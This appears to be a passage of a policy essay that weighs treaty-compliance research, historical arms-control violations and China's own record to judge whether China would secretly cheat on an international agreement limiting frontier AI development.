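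von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, explains the difficulty by comparison with a badly run drug trial. If doctors let people choose whether to take a drug, the sick will take it and the healthy won't, and a later comparison of the two groups will mix up the effect of the drug with the effect of the illness. Treaties have the same problem in reverse, since the governments that sign are mostly the "healthy" ones.

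Her data cover the same monetary rule that Simmons studied, in up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations, or 26 percent. Countries that had not accepted it did so in 1,326 of 1,746, or 76 percent. The treaty does not explain the whole 50-point difference, because the future signatories had begun to change before they signed. Starting about four years before signing, the share of them with restrictions fell from 70 percent to 31 percent, partly because the Fund discouraged countries from signing until they had removed their restrictions.

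Simmons had controlled for the differences she could measure and still found that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely. von Stein's worry was about differences nobody can measure, such as a government's real commitment to open markets. In simplified form, her model has one equation for a country's inclination to sign and another for a signatory's inclination to break the rule:

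- inclination to sign = θ + γw + μ
- inclination to break the rule = α + βx + ε

Here w and x are measured facts about the country, such as its economic growth, θ and α are baselines, and γ and β are weights. μ and ε contain everything unmeasured. If the same hidden trait makes a government more eager to sign and less inclined to cheat, μ and ε move in opposite directions, and an ordinary regression attributes the trait's effect to the treaty. Von Stein estimated their correlation at −0.53. After correcting for it, she found that the treaty reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them, and by almost nothing after that.

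Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time. Signing is burdensome, so the governments that sign are those that mean to comply, and once they have signed, they try harder to avoid a breach because it would hurt their reputation. Simmons and Hopkins also found technical faults in von Stein's correction for selection. When they ran her model assuming no hidden selection, the first-year effect was 13.7 points, compared with 9.8 when the model allowed for selection. Most of the gap between her results and Simmons's came from other choices, especially how each handled the passage of time. When Simmons and Hopkins matched signatories with similar nonsignatories, they got effects close to Simmons's original ones.

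They probably have the stronger statistical argument, but neither side disputes that states choose which treaties to join. This weakens some inferences about AI from either country's treaty record. A good Chinese record under treaties that required little of China would be almost no evidence of whether it would comply with one that required it to stop building its most valuable technology. A clean American record would also be weak evidence to the extent that the United States declines to join treaties it doesn't mean to keep.

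The covert-project claim also reverses the selection effect in the monetary data, where whatever made governments sign also made them comply. Dodge and Hochberg think China would sign *because* it plans to cheat. This can happen, as it did with Chyzh's bosses, but it is unlikely when signing requires steps a cheater would want to avoid. The Fund got honest signatories largely by encouraging countries to sign only after they had removed their restrictions. An AI agreement could use the same method by requiring both governments to declare their large data centers and admit inspectors *before* any limits took effect. A government that planned to cheat would then have to take a large risk early on and might prefer to stay out, whereas a vague declaration would screen out nobody.

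### The power to hide is also the power to stop

The Party's control, which the regime argument treats as a danger, would also make an agreement easier to carry out, because a Party that can order a laboratory to train a model in secret can also order it not to. In November 2020 Chinese authorities halted the share sale of Ant Group, Jack Ma's financial company, two days before trading was due to begin. It would have been the largest stock market debut in history. No court intervened, and Ma dropped out of public view for months. An American president who wanted to stop OpenAI from training a model might need a new statute and would almost certainly face a lawsuit. China therefore looks like the safer partner if the fear is that one side will fail to restrain its own companies.

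Beijing's ability to stop its laboratories doesn't show that it would do so. The original argument has the same flaw, because it infers an intention to cheat from an ability to conceal. Tight government control makes intermediate outcomes less likely, such as a half-kept agreement that companies evade while the government tries to catch them, but it doesn't indicate whether the government would comply thoroughly or cheat thoroughly.

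Control may be looser in practice. During China's campaign against air pollution after 2013, local officials in Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitoring equipment. They stopped only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Provincial officials who saw a successful AI company as their route to growth and promotion might shield it similarly. That would in effect breach the agreement, though it would not be a covert project.

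Weak control over companies would make it harder for Beijing to guarantee that every laboratory had stopped, and also harder to gather scattered chips and researchers into one secret project without a leak. The Party claims authority over every company in the country, so the government can't easily blame a large violation on a rogue firm. American negotiators could use that claim by having the agreement state in advance that the Chinese government is responsible for any such violation.

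### The same premises applied to the United States

The premises about secrecy also partly fit the United States. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. Most of Congress knew little about the project, although Soviet spies had infiltrated it. After September 2001, the National Security Agency intercepted Americans' communications without warrants, with help from telephone companies. The public learned of this from the *New York Times* in December 2005. US law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen produced it, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid an inventor to publish.

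A more recent example suggests that Washington, too, can stop a frontier company quickly. Dodge and Hochberg write that in June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a vaguely worded demand to treat its newest models as export-controlled, and that the company withdrew Mythos and Fable from public release.

They still maintain that during the Cold War America's own institutions "precluded any form of cheating", which is too strong. In 1970 Richard Nixon ordered the destruction of the country's toxin weapons. CIA officials kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin anyway, and it was still in storage in March 1975, when the treaty banning biological and toxin weapons took effect. The amount was tiny and the officials were disobeying the president, so this was nothing like a covert project. But American institutions did not prevent it, although they did expose it later that year, when a Senate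 committee held public hearings on the matter.

The United States can also classify research and command companies, so if those powers were enough to predict cheating, they would predict American cheating too. Few people who make the regime argument would accept that conclusion, and they would be right to reject it, because whether a government cheats also depends on what it would gain and lose.

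The toxin hearings point to a difference between the United States and China in how long a secret can last and who can end it. Congress controls the budget and can compel testimony. An American company can refuse an order and go to court. An engineer at an American laboratory who discovered a forbidden project could take it to a reporter, an inspector general or a member of Congress, though she might be prosecuted if the work was classified. Bloomberg published the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, whereas a similar letter from a Chinese ministry to DeepSeek might well remain secret for years.

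The gap in openness that Jack Clark described for safety research extends to newspapers and court filings. The same agreement would therefore give Beijing more assurance than it gave Washington, and an agreement that relied on each side's ordinary openness would be a bad deal for the United States. Dodge and Hochberg add that arms control treaties limited what the United States could learn about the weapons they covered, while an adversary that ignored the rules went on learning. With AI, researchers in a secret program would learn things that the side that complied had agreed not to find out.

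The difference is largest while private companies do the frontier work. If the United States moved its most advanced AI development into a classified government program, as some American strategists want, far fewer people would know about it, and those who did would face prison for talking about it. Chinese officials would then have much the same reason to worry about a hidden American project as Americans have to worry about a Chinese one.

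Two concerns therefore remain specific to China. Cheating is less likely to be exposed from inside the country, and, if Xi rules as a boss, there is some statistical evidence that leaders like him break more of the agreements they sign. Both are reasons to demand stronger verification from China than its own institutions would supply, but neither makes it close to certain that China would cheat. China has also been a one-party state since 1949, throughout its membership in every arms control treaty it has joined. If it has kept some of those treaties and broken others, the nature of the regime cannot explain the difference.

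## Historical precedent and China's own record

Strategists who expect Beijing to cheat usually cite interwar Germany and the Soviet Union before discussing China. Dodge and Hochberg cite both. The German and Soviet governments did cheat, but how long they got away with it varied widely from case to case.

### Germany and the Soviet Union

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) cut the German army to 100,000 men and denied it tanks, military aircraft, submarines and poison gas. Several hundred Allied officers inspected German barracks and factories until January 1927. The army evaded the inspectors partly by going abroad. From 1925 German pilots trained at Lipetsk, south of Moscow, and German crews later tried out tanks near Kazan, both with Soviet help, while a German-backed office in the Netherlands designed submarines. The *Manchester Guardian* exposed the army's dealings with the Soviets in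 December 1926, and the Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann attacked them in the German parliament later that month, but the Lipetsk school stayed open until 1933. In 1935 Hitler openly announced a new air force.

Dodge and Hochberg accept that the other parties knew about the violations and blame a lack of political will to enforce the treaty. Versailles is therefore a good precedent for violations that go unpunished, but not for ones that go undetected. It also counts against the argument that autocracies cheat because nothing at home restrains them, since Germany was a parliamentary democracy when the violations began and some of its chancellors knew about them. Most Germans thought the victors had forced the treaty on them, which probably mattered more than Germany's form of government.

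The Soviet biological weapons program fits the claim about China much better. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in 1972. The convention had no inspectors, and soon after signing it, Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion of the work it banned. Much of that work took place inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organization, and the whole program employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible for years.

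American officials suspected Soviet noncompliance and first formally reported it in January 1984, according to the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025). But outsiders had no clear idea of the program's scale until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin confirmed the program's existence in April 1992. The State Department believes that Russia then took over the program instead of dismantling it, and that it continues today.

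A government signed a ban, ran a large secret program in breach of it for about 17 years, and hid the work in laboratories that also had an innocent use. This is evidence against the view that a covert AI project is far-fetched.

The Soviet Union was much less successful at hiding a radar that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country, facing outward, because a radar deep inside could help guide interceptors. Each side checked compliance using its own satellites and other remote sensors, known as national technical means. Around 1979 the Soviets began building a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometers from the nearest border, and American satellites found it in 1983, still under construction. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space, let a group of American congressmen visit in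 1987, and admitted in 1989 that it broke the treaty. The radar never went into operation.

Both breaches came from the same government in the same years, but the Soviets also kept some agreements. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, they destroyed 1,846 missiles in front of American inspectors. The inspections ended in 2001, and the United States later accused Russia of developing a missile that the treaty banned. These few cases can't prove much, but Moscow's conduct seems to have depended heavily on its chance of getting caught.

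### Promises about missiles and reactors

China's own arms control record starts badly. In February 1992, China promised the United States in writing to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, through which exporting countries try to limit the spread of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. In return, the United States lifted sanctions. American officials said that within a year China had shipped M-11 missiles or parts to Pakistan, and the United States imposed new sanctions in August 1993.

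Part of the dispute was over what China had promised. The M-11's advertised range was just under 300 kilometers, so China could say that the missile fell outside the guidelines. But its payload was heavier than 500 kilograms, and it could fly farther with a lighter one. A joint statement in October 1994 closed this loophole by covering any missile "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers. In November 2000, China promised more broadly not to help any country develop missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. In September 2001, the United States sanctioned another Chinese company for supplying Pakistan's missile program.

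The U.S. State Department points out that the missile regime is voluntary and has no verification provisions, so these were political promises and not treaty obligations. The sellers were state-owned companies. Nobody outside China can say who approved each sale, but complete ballistic missiles are hard to export without the government's knowledge. China published export rules for missile technology in 2002. Later U.S. penalties mostly concerned parts and know-how, which is an improvement but not a clean record.

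China behaved differently over Iran. In October 1997 it promised to start no new nuclear cooperation with Tehran, and it dropped the sale of a uranium conversion plant. As far as the public record shows, it kept this promise. In return, Washington put into effect a long-stalled agreement that let American companies sell reactors to China. Pakistan was China's main partner against India, while Iran was a customer Beijing could disappoint without much harm to itself. China therefore had less to gain from cheating over Iran than over Pakistan, and the reward for complying was larger.

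### Biological and chemical weapons

The State Department's annual reports are the main public source on China's treaty compliance. In these reports, a "violation" means that the US government has determined that a country broke a legal obligation. A "concern" means that the government has reason to suspect a breach, but doubts about the facts or the law have prevented a determination. For political promises, the department uses the term "adherence" instead of "compliance."

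By these definitions, the U.S. State Department has concerns about China's compliance with the BWC but has not found a violation. It assesses that China had an offensive biological weapons program from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, with production at sites in Beijing and Lingbao, and that China reportedly weaponized ricin, botulinum toxin, anthrax, plague and other agents. China joined the convention in 1984. If those dates are right, the Chinese state secretly ran a program that breached the convention for several years after joining.

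It is odd, then, that the department expresses only "concern" about China when it calls Russia and North Korea violators. The most likely reason is that its formal finding on the old program is about disposal. The department says it lacks the information to determine whether China destroyed the program or converted it to peaceful use. China has filed the convention's yearly declarations since 1989 but has never mentioned the two sites or admitted to an offensive program. This silence is the most damaging part of the case, because the declarations are meant to clear up such doubts and China would lose little by admitting to an old program.

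The concerns about current work are weaker. Chinese military medical institutions study marine toxins, and China leaves this research out of its declarations. The convention permits research for protective purposes, so the same experiment can be legal or illegal depending on its aim. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs stresses the country's laws on the subject, including export controls on dual-use biological materials since 2002, but these laws do not show what military laboratories do.

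The Chemical Weapons Convention does have inspectors, and they have confirmed that none of the former production facilities China declared when it joined in 1997 can still make weapons. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the State Department said China "appears to be violating" the convention with research on drug-based agents and toxins. But when American diplomats raised the matter with the convention's members in November 2024, they expressed a much milder concern about China's "interest" in such agents.

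Readers also have to take much of this on trust, because some findings appear only in classified annexes. In *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, the Federation of American Scientists criticized an earlier edition, published in 2020, for offering little evidence. The department also assesses its own government, and for 2024 it found the United States in compliance with all its obligations.

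### The alleged nuclear test of 2020

On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had secretly conducted a nuclear test on June 22, 2020, and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. ThePrint reported that he accused the Chinese military of hiding its explosions "because it recognized these tests violate test ban commitments." If the accusation is true, this would be the closest case in China's record to a covert project, because the state, under Xi, would have secretly broken a commitment on a strategic technology and tried to deceive the monitors.

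China announced a moratorium on nuclear testing in July 1996 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September. Neither China nor the United States has ratified it, and it is not in force. Under international law, signatories are expected not to defeat a treaty's purpose before it takes effect, but compliance with the test ban depends mostly on voluntary restraint.

The treaty's organization, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide network of sensors. On the day of DiNanno's speech, the CTBTO (2026) said the network could detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, and had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the alleged time. On February 17, the CTBTO (2026) added that the sensors had picked up two very small events 12 seconds apart on the day of the alleged test. Both were far below the 500-tonne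 level, and the organization could not say with confidence what caused them.

On the same day, the State Department's Christopher Yeaw said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 450 miles away at Lop Nur, China's test site, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. Yeaw saw very little chance that it was anything but "a singular explosion." Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian group that monitors nuclear tests, agreed that the ratio of different seismic waves was consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from one station, so Dando would neither confirm nor rule out a test. The location is also in doubt, because the two events that the CTBTO described were more than 100 kilometers from the test site, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026).

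An ordinary underground explosion that produced this signal would have a yield of perhaps tens of tons. The United States argues that China used decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the rock as seismic waves. Dando thought a cavity could hide a blast of hundreds of tons or even a kiloton. American and Soviet tests during the Cold War showed that the method works.

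In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, independent researchers Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of the site's northern tunnels from March 26 and June 25, 2020, and saw no significant change. They note that the site is large and that a test might leave no trace visible from above.

Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the network's recordings from June 21 to 23 again for faint signals resembling earlier events nearby, and found 30 events in the region, 12 of them on June 22. Twenty of the 30 occurred within the same nine hours of the day, and Kitov attributes most of them to open-pit mining and other industry. The network's official bulletin lists one event for June 22, which was too strong to be the alleged test. Kitov also warns that a cavity about 20 meters in radius could hide a one-kiloton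 explosion from the seismometers, although radioactive gas might leak out through cracks in hard rock.

None of this confirms the accusation or could rule out a well-hidden test. The rest of the American case depends on intelligence that nobody outside government can assess. DiNanno claimed to know why the Chinese military hid its tests, which seismic data can't show. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether the government had more than the seismic readings. In mid-February, PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) noted that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the charge.

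The timing of the accusation also raises suspicion. In April 2025, almost five years after the alleged test, the State Department's unclassified report listed no new problems with testing moratoria and repeated a general concern about China's lack of transparency. In October 2025, Donald Trump said that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His officials made the much firmer accusation ten months after the April report. Beijing calls the accusation a pretext. But Rodgers and Bermudez offer an innocent explanation, suggesting that American experiments between 2021 and 2023, which used conventional explosives to study hidden tests, may have helped analysts interpret the old data.

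China might also have complied with the treaty as it interprets it. The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, and the American zero-yield standard, which bars experiments that set off a self-sustaining chain reaction, is an interpretation that negotiators never wrote down. Rodgers and Bermudez raise the possibility that a safety experiment went wrong. That would be less sinister than a weapons test, but it would not explain why China had dug a cavity to muffle the explosion.

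China denies the allegations. Its ambassador said in Geneva that it had "always adhered" to its commitment to suspend testing, Newsday reported, and China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026) marked the moratorium's thirtieth anniversary in July by describing it as a record of "restraint, reliability, and responsibility." In September, Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the US and Chinese governments had been quietly discussing the suspected tests. They have since discussed visits to each other's nuclear facilities, an idea that came from the Chinese side, according to a CNN source in CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). This is mildly reassuring, but the facilities under discussion are laboratories, and touring them would reveal little about what happened in a tunnel in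 2020.

### Two statements on one day

American skeptics still quote two statements that Xi Jinping made alongside Barack Obama in the White House Rose Garden on September 25, 2015. One was that the two presidents had agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage against governments.

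The hacking did fall. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that break-ins by China-based groups had dropped by about 90 percent in two years. Much of the decline may have had other causes, because it began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The United States had just indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking, and Xi was reorganizing the armed forces. Washington also threatened sanctions in the weeks before the summit. In early 2018, American intelligence chiefs still put the volume of hacking well below its earlier level.

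By the end of that year officials were saying China had broken the agreement. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. Several allied governments joined the accusation. The two men have never stood trial, but the technical evidence was detailed and came from more than one country. Some of the hacking in the indictment had continued through the supposedly quiet period, and the work had moved from soldiers to intelligence officers and their contractors, who were harder to spot. The trade war was well under way by then, so China also had less American goodwill to lose.

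This is the most useful precedent for a political agreement on AI, and it supports both sides of the debate. Pressure changed the Chinese state's behavior for a while, but the state later resumed in secret what it had promised not to do.

Xi also said that China "does not intend to pursue militarization" of the Spratly Islands, disputed reefs in the South China Sea where it was building artificial islands. By the end of 2016, commercial satellites had photographed anti-aircraft guns there, and in 2018 American officials said that China had installed anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles. China replied that defensive equipment on its own territory was not militarization.

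It is fair to say that Xi misled his audience. But he had described an intention, offered no definition and signed nothing, and China built the runways and shelters where commercial satellites could photograph them. The episode is a reason to get precise terms in writing, but it is weaker evidence about whether China would secretly break terms it had agreed to.

### Trade rules and a banned gas

China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001 and has lost many disputes there since. It usually responds by changing the measure ruled against, though often late and narrowly. In 2012, for example, a WTO panel ruled that China was discriminating against foreign payment-card companies, but American Express did not get its license to clear domestic payments until 2020. In 2018, three trade scholars at the Cato Institute, James Bacchus, Simon Lester and Huan Zhu, examined the 22 completed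 disputes and found that in all but one China had moved at least some way toward opening its market.

American trade officials reply that the worst practices never reach a WTO panel. China was years late in reporting its local subsidies, and its officials can pressure a foreign company to hand over technology without writing anything down. Both sides can be right, because China tends to comply with specific rulings but takes advantage where a rule is vague or evidence is hard to collect. The United States does not always comply either. After losing a case over its cotton subsidies, it paid Brazil about $147 million a year so that it could keep the subsidies in place.

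The CFC-11 case involves real concealment, though apparently not by the state. CFC-11 is an ozone-destroying gas once used to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol, a binding treaty, banned its production worldwide from 2010. Its concentration in the air should then have fallen at a steadily faster rate, but Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in 2018 that global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year after 2012.

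The following year Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China. They combined wind models with readings from monitoring stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which sample air that has often blown over China. They found that emissions from eastern China had risen from about 6,400 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 to about 13,400 in 2014–2017. The extra 7,000 tonnes came mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces and made up at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile found Chinese foam makers who freely admitted to using the gas because it was cheap.

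Beijing denied that the problem was so large, but it sent inspectors, closed workshops and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, below their level before the increase, and global emissions had also returned to roughly their earlier level. Chinese inspectors never announced finding factories big enough to explain thousands of tonnes a year, so some of the emissions remain unexplained. Even so, treaty enforcement worked about as well as it ever does. Foreign scientists detected the breach without entering the country, and it had mostly stopped within two years of the first report. But the state had little reason to protect a few foam makers, and it would have much more reason to protect a leading AI laboratory.

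### Agreements that attract no attention

Lists of accusations against China leave out the agreements it hasn't been accused of breaking. One rarely mentioned example is a 1997 treaty with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan that limits the troops and heavy weapons each side may keep within 100 kilometers of their borders with China. The parties inspect each other's forces, and none has publicly accused China of cheating. The treaty sets a binding limit on Chinese military power and allows foreign inspectors on Chinese soil, which skeptics often say Beijing would never accept.

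China made similar agreements with India in 1993 and 1996, but they were looser and had no comparable inspections. After a deadly border clash in 2020, India accused China of violating them by massing troops, and China blamed India. Britain has said since 2021 that China is in breach of the 1984 treaty on Hong Kong, where, as on the Indian border, China acted openly.

The table grades the main cases.

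| Commitment | Legal force | Who broke it | Strength of the evidence | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile exports, 1992–2000 | Political | State-owned companies | Strong, though China disputes it | New export rules; sales of parts continued |
| Biological weapons | Binding | The state | US assessment of a past program; officially a "concern" | China has admitted nothing |
| Chemical weapons | Binding | Possibly research institutes | Alleged | Unresolved |
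| Nuclear testing | Mostly political | The state, if anyone | Alleged; seismic data inconclusive | Denial, then talks |
| Commercial hacking, 2015 | Political | Hackers tied to the state | Strong, but untested at trial | Fell, then returned |
| Spratly Islands, 2015 | Stated intention | The state, openly | Proved | Never reversed |
| WTO rules | Binding | The state, mostly openly | Proved in rulings | Mostly corrected, often late |
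| CFC-11 | Binding | Companies | Proved | Corrected by 2019 |
| Nuclear aid to Iran, 1997 | Political | Nobody, as far as is known | No public accusation of note | Kept |
| Border forces, 1997 | Binding, with inspections | Nobody, as far as is known | No public accusation | Kept |

### How far the record should move a reader

Bayes' rule gives a rough way to turn such a record into a forecast. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose a reader starts out 40 percent confident that China would run a covert project, which is odds of 0.4 to 0.6, or about 0.67. The reader then learns of a past breach that is three times as likely to appear in the record of a government that would cheat on an AI agreement as in the record of one that would not. The odds triple to 2, a probability of 67 percent. If the breach is only 1.2 times as likely, the odds rise to 0.8 and the probability to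 44 percent.

Almost everything therefore depends on the ratio. It should be high when leaders ordered and hid a breach for the sake of a technology they valued. Anyone judging Moscow in 1992 should have given the Soviet biological program a high ratio. CFC-11 deserves a ratio close to 1, because foam makers would probably cut costs under either kind of government. The Spratly statement might deserve 1.2. The missile sales and the return of commercial hacking fall in between, since both involved the state and some secrecy, but neither broke a treaty.

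An alleged breach should count for less than a proved one. Suppose a future cheater had a 60 percent chance of conducting a secret test in 2020, and an honest government had a 20 percent chance (perhaps by accident, or under a looser definition of a test). Suppose also that Washington had a 90 percent chance of making the accusation if the test took place and a 30 percent chance if it did not. The accusation was then 66 percent likely if China is a future cheater and 42 percent likely if it isn't, so the ratio is about 1.6, compared with 3 for a proved test. A reader who began with a 40 percent estimate that China would cheat should raise it to 51 percent after the accusation, or to 67 percent if there were solid public proof of the test.

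The cases are not independent, since several come from the same leaders in the same period of worsening relations with the United States. Multiplying five breaches together at 1.2 each would move the same reader from 40 percent to 62, so the true figure would be lower than that. The promises that China kept are evidence in the other direction, but usually weak evidence, because China gave up little by keeping most of them.

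A Chinese analyst could compile a similar record for the United States, starting with its withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, when international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. But Washington left that deal openly, and China's record includes more secrecy. The missile sales, the hacking and the old biological program all involved some concealment, and the alleged test, if it happened, would be the most serious case. None of those four commitments gave inspectors the right to enter China.

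## Direct evidence of a secret state AGI program

Proof that China has a secret AGI program today would be more useful to a negotiator than evidence of old missile sales. It might be a leaked order, a budget, a data center with no declared owner, or testimony from someone who had worked on the project. The American claims that have drawn the most attention included no such evidence.

### Altman's warning in 2017

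Sam Altman's story of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" became public in April 2026, nine years after he first told it. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported it in the *New Yorker* investigation "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) discusses the national security concerns it raised.

*Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that when intelligence officials asked Altman how he knew about the project, he answered, "I've heard things." He made similar claims at several meetings and promised evidence, but never supplied it.

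Summaries of the investigation differ on what the officials did next. Kanchwala writes that intelligence agencies looked into the claim and found no evidence of such a project. Landymore writes in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan* that a single official concluded the story "was just being used as a sales pitch." If several agencies had searched their intercepts and questioned their informants, finding nothing would be fairly good evidence that no large project existed in 2017. A single official might only have asked a few colleagues for their opinion. Landymore's version is safer to rely on because it claims less.

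Other parts of the investigation support the official's suspicion. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz says that Altman was already comparing AI to the Manhattan Project before OpenAI existed, including in an email to Elon Musk in May 2015. Altman named China as the rival when the subject was national security and Google when it was business. In 2017 OpenAI's leaders considered what staff called the "countries plan", which meant raising money by playing governments such as China's and Russia's against each other. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described it as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation would need to fund the company. OpenAI dropped the plan after some employees threatened to quit, and has since said it was one of many ideas. A company looking for ways to raise money from rivalry between states clearly stood to benefit from the claim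 that China had its own Manhattan Project.

Altman may still have heard a distorted account of something real. In March 2016, China approved a 15-year brain research project that gave priority to brain-inspired AI, and in July 2017 it published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Someone passing on news of either could have made it sound like a crash program. But both were public, and a rumor without a source cannot be checked. The official's conclusion is also dated, because even a thorough search in 2017 would reveal little about what China might have started later.

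### The Commission's recommendation

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, gave official standing to the idea of a race to AGI. Its top recommendation in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of its annual report, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. Under this program, the government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the defense secretary would give the industry's supplies a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's highest priority.

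Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners and an adviser to Palantir's chief executive, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024), but he did not say that it was racing in secret.

The commissioners did not say which passages of the chapter were supposed to show this. The most relevant are these:

- China built its atomic bomb in 1964 through a national program, Project 596, and later ran large state research programs that helped to produce, among other things, what was for a time the world's fastest supercomputer.
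- The government's 2017 plan aims to make China a leader in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030.
- State-led investment in the chip industry since 2014 had exceeded $150 billion by March 2024, and a government-backed fund raised another $47.5 billion that May.
- Government departments planned to raise the country's total computing power by about half between 2023 and 2025.
- China is pursuing "numerous government-led and ostensibly private efforts" to develop advanced AI models.

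A government secretly building AGI would probably do most of these things, but so would one that only wanted strong chip and AI industries. Project 596 is the most interesting item because it was secret and succeeded. The Party has also been centralizing its control of research, and the Central Commission on Science and Technology it announced in March 2023 could presumably direct a similar project. Few people doubt that China could organize a secret program, and this evidence shows that it could.

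The USCC chapter also contains evidence that a crash program would have been difficult. It cites research showing that most of the state's investment funds for strategic industries disappoint, partly because of incompetent management and aversion to risk. It also quotes two China analysts who thought that the huge stocks of advanced chips held by American companies were "largely out of reach" for Chinese ones. A state project could partly overcome the shortage by pooling Chinese companies' chips, but that would leave the companies fewer for commercial work, and people would notice.

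The journalist Garrison Lovely criticized the report in detail on the day it came out, in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. He pointed out that the 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in sections recommending that the United States race to build it. He found no evidence in the report for Helberg's statement, and Helberg did not answer his request for comment. Lovely did not rule out that China was rushing to build AGI, but he asked why, if there was solid evidence, the commissioners had left it out. They might have had classified reasons, but they could have said so without revealing them.

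Lovely's other arguments are weaker. He observed that the 2017 plan set a target of one trillion yuan for the AI industry in 2030, which suggests normal industrial growth. But a public industrial plan would contain such targets whether or not a secret project existed. He also listed the Commission's technical mistakes, such as references to a product called "ChatGPT-3" that never existed, and a definition that requires AGI only to match humans but also to surpass the sharpest of them at every task. These mistakes are a reason to trust the Commission's technical judgment less, though they would not matter much if it had produced a document or a witness.

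Lovely later added a comment by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who summarized the physicist Steve Hsu's account of his conversations with investors, officials and researchers in China in 2024. Hsu had long predicted that Chinese science would overtake the West, so he had no obvious reason to play down China's ambitions. In Gwern's summary, "There is no Chinese Manhattan Project", and nobody would spend a billion dollars on a single training run without explicit support from the top. This account is thirdhand, and people working on a secret project would be unlikely to tell a visiting American about it. But it suggests that Chinese investors and researchers outside any such project had seen no sign of the money and people it would need.

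No commissioner seems to have replied to Lovely directly, but two of them defended the recommendation to Axios (2025) in February, soon after DeepSeek's R1 model startled American observers. Michael Kuiken said he had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them "at any time", and not to rely on the intelligence agencies for a warning. Randall Schriver worried more about complacency than about a lack of regulation. In May, The Washington Times (2025) quoted Kuiken as saying of the Chinese, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain", and adding that Americans should assume so "at all times".

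Military planners often prepare for the worst case, and Kuiken's advice to always assume a hidden capability is a reasonable way to prepare for surprise. But it isn't evidence that China has one, because he would assume it either way. His advice not to wait for the intelligence agencies would also be odd if he had seen them report a secret program.

DeepSeek is a poor example of what he feared, because the company published R1's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, for anyone to download and run. Americans were surprised because they had underestimated a company that was working largely in public.

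*Two Loops*, a later working paper by the Commission's own staff (Luong, 2026), describes Chinese strategy rather differently. It says that China's theory of AI leadership relies on widespread adoption and steady improvement instead of "a single breakthrough model". Most leading Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, and the government wants AI in factories, hospitals and public offices. In 2025 Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft invested at least $350 billion in AI infrastructure. The main Chinese cloud providers invested less than $40 billion by one estimate, although another put total Chinese investment at $98 billion.

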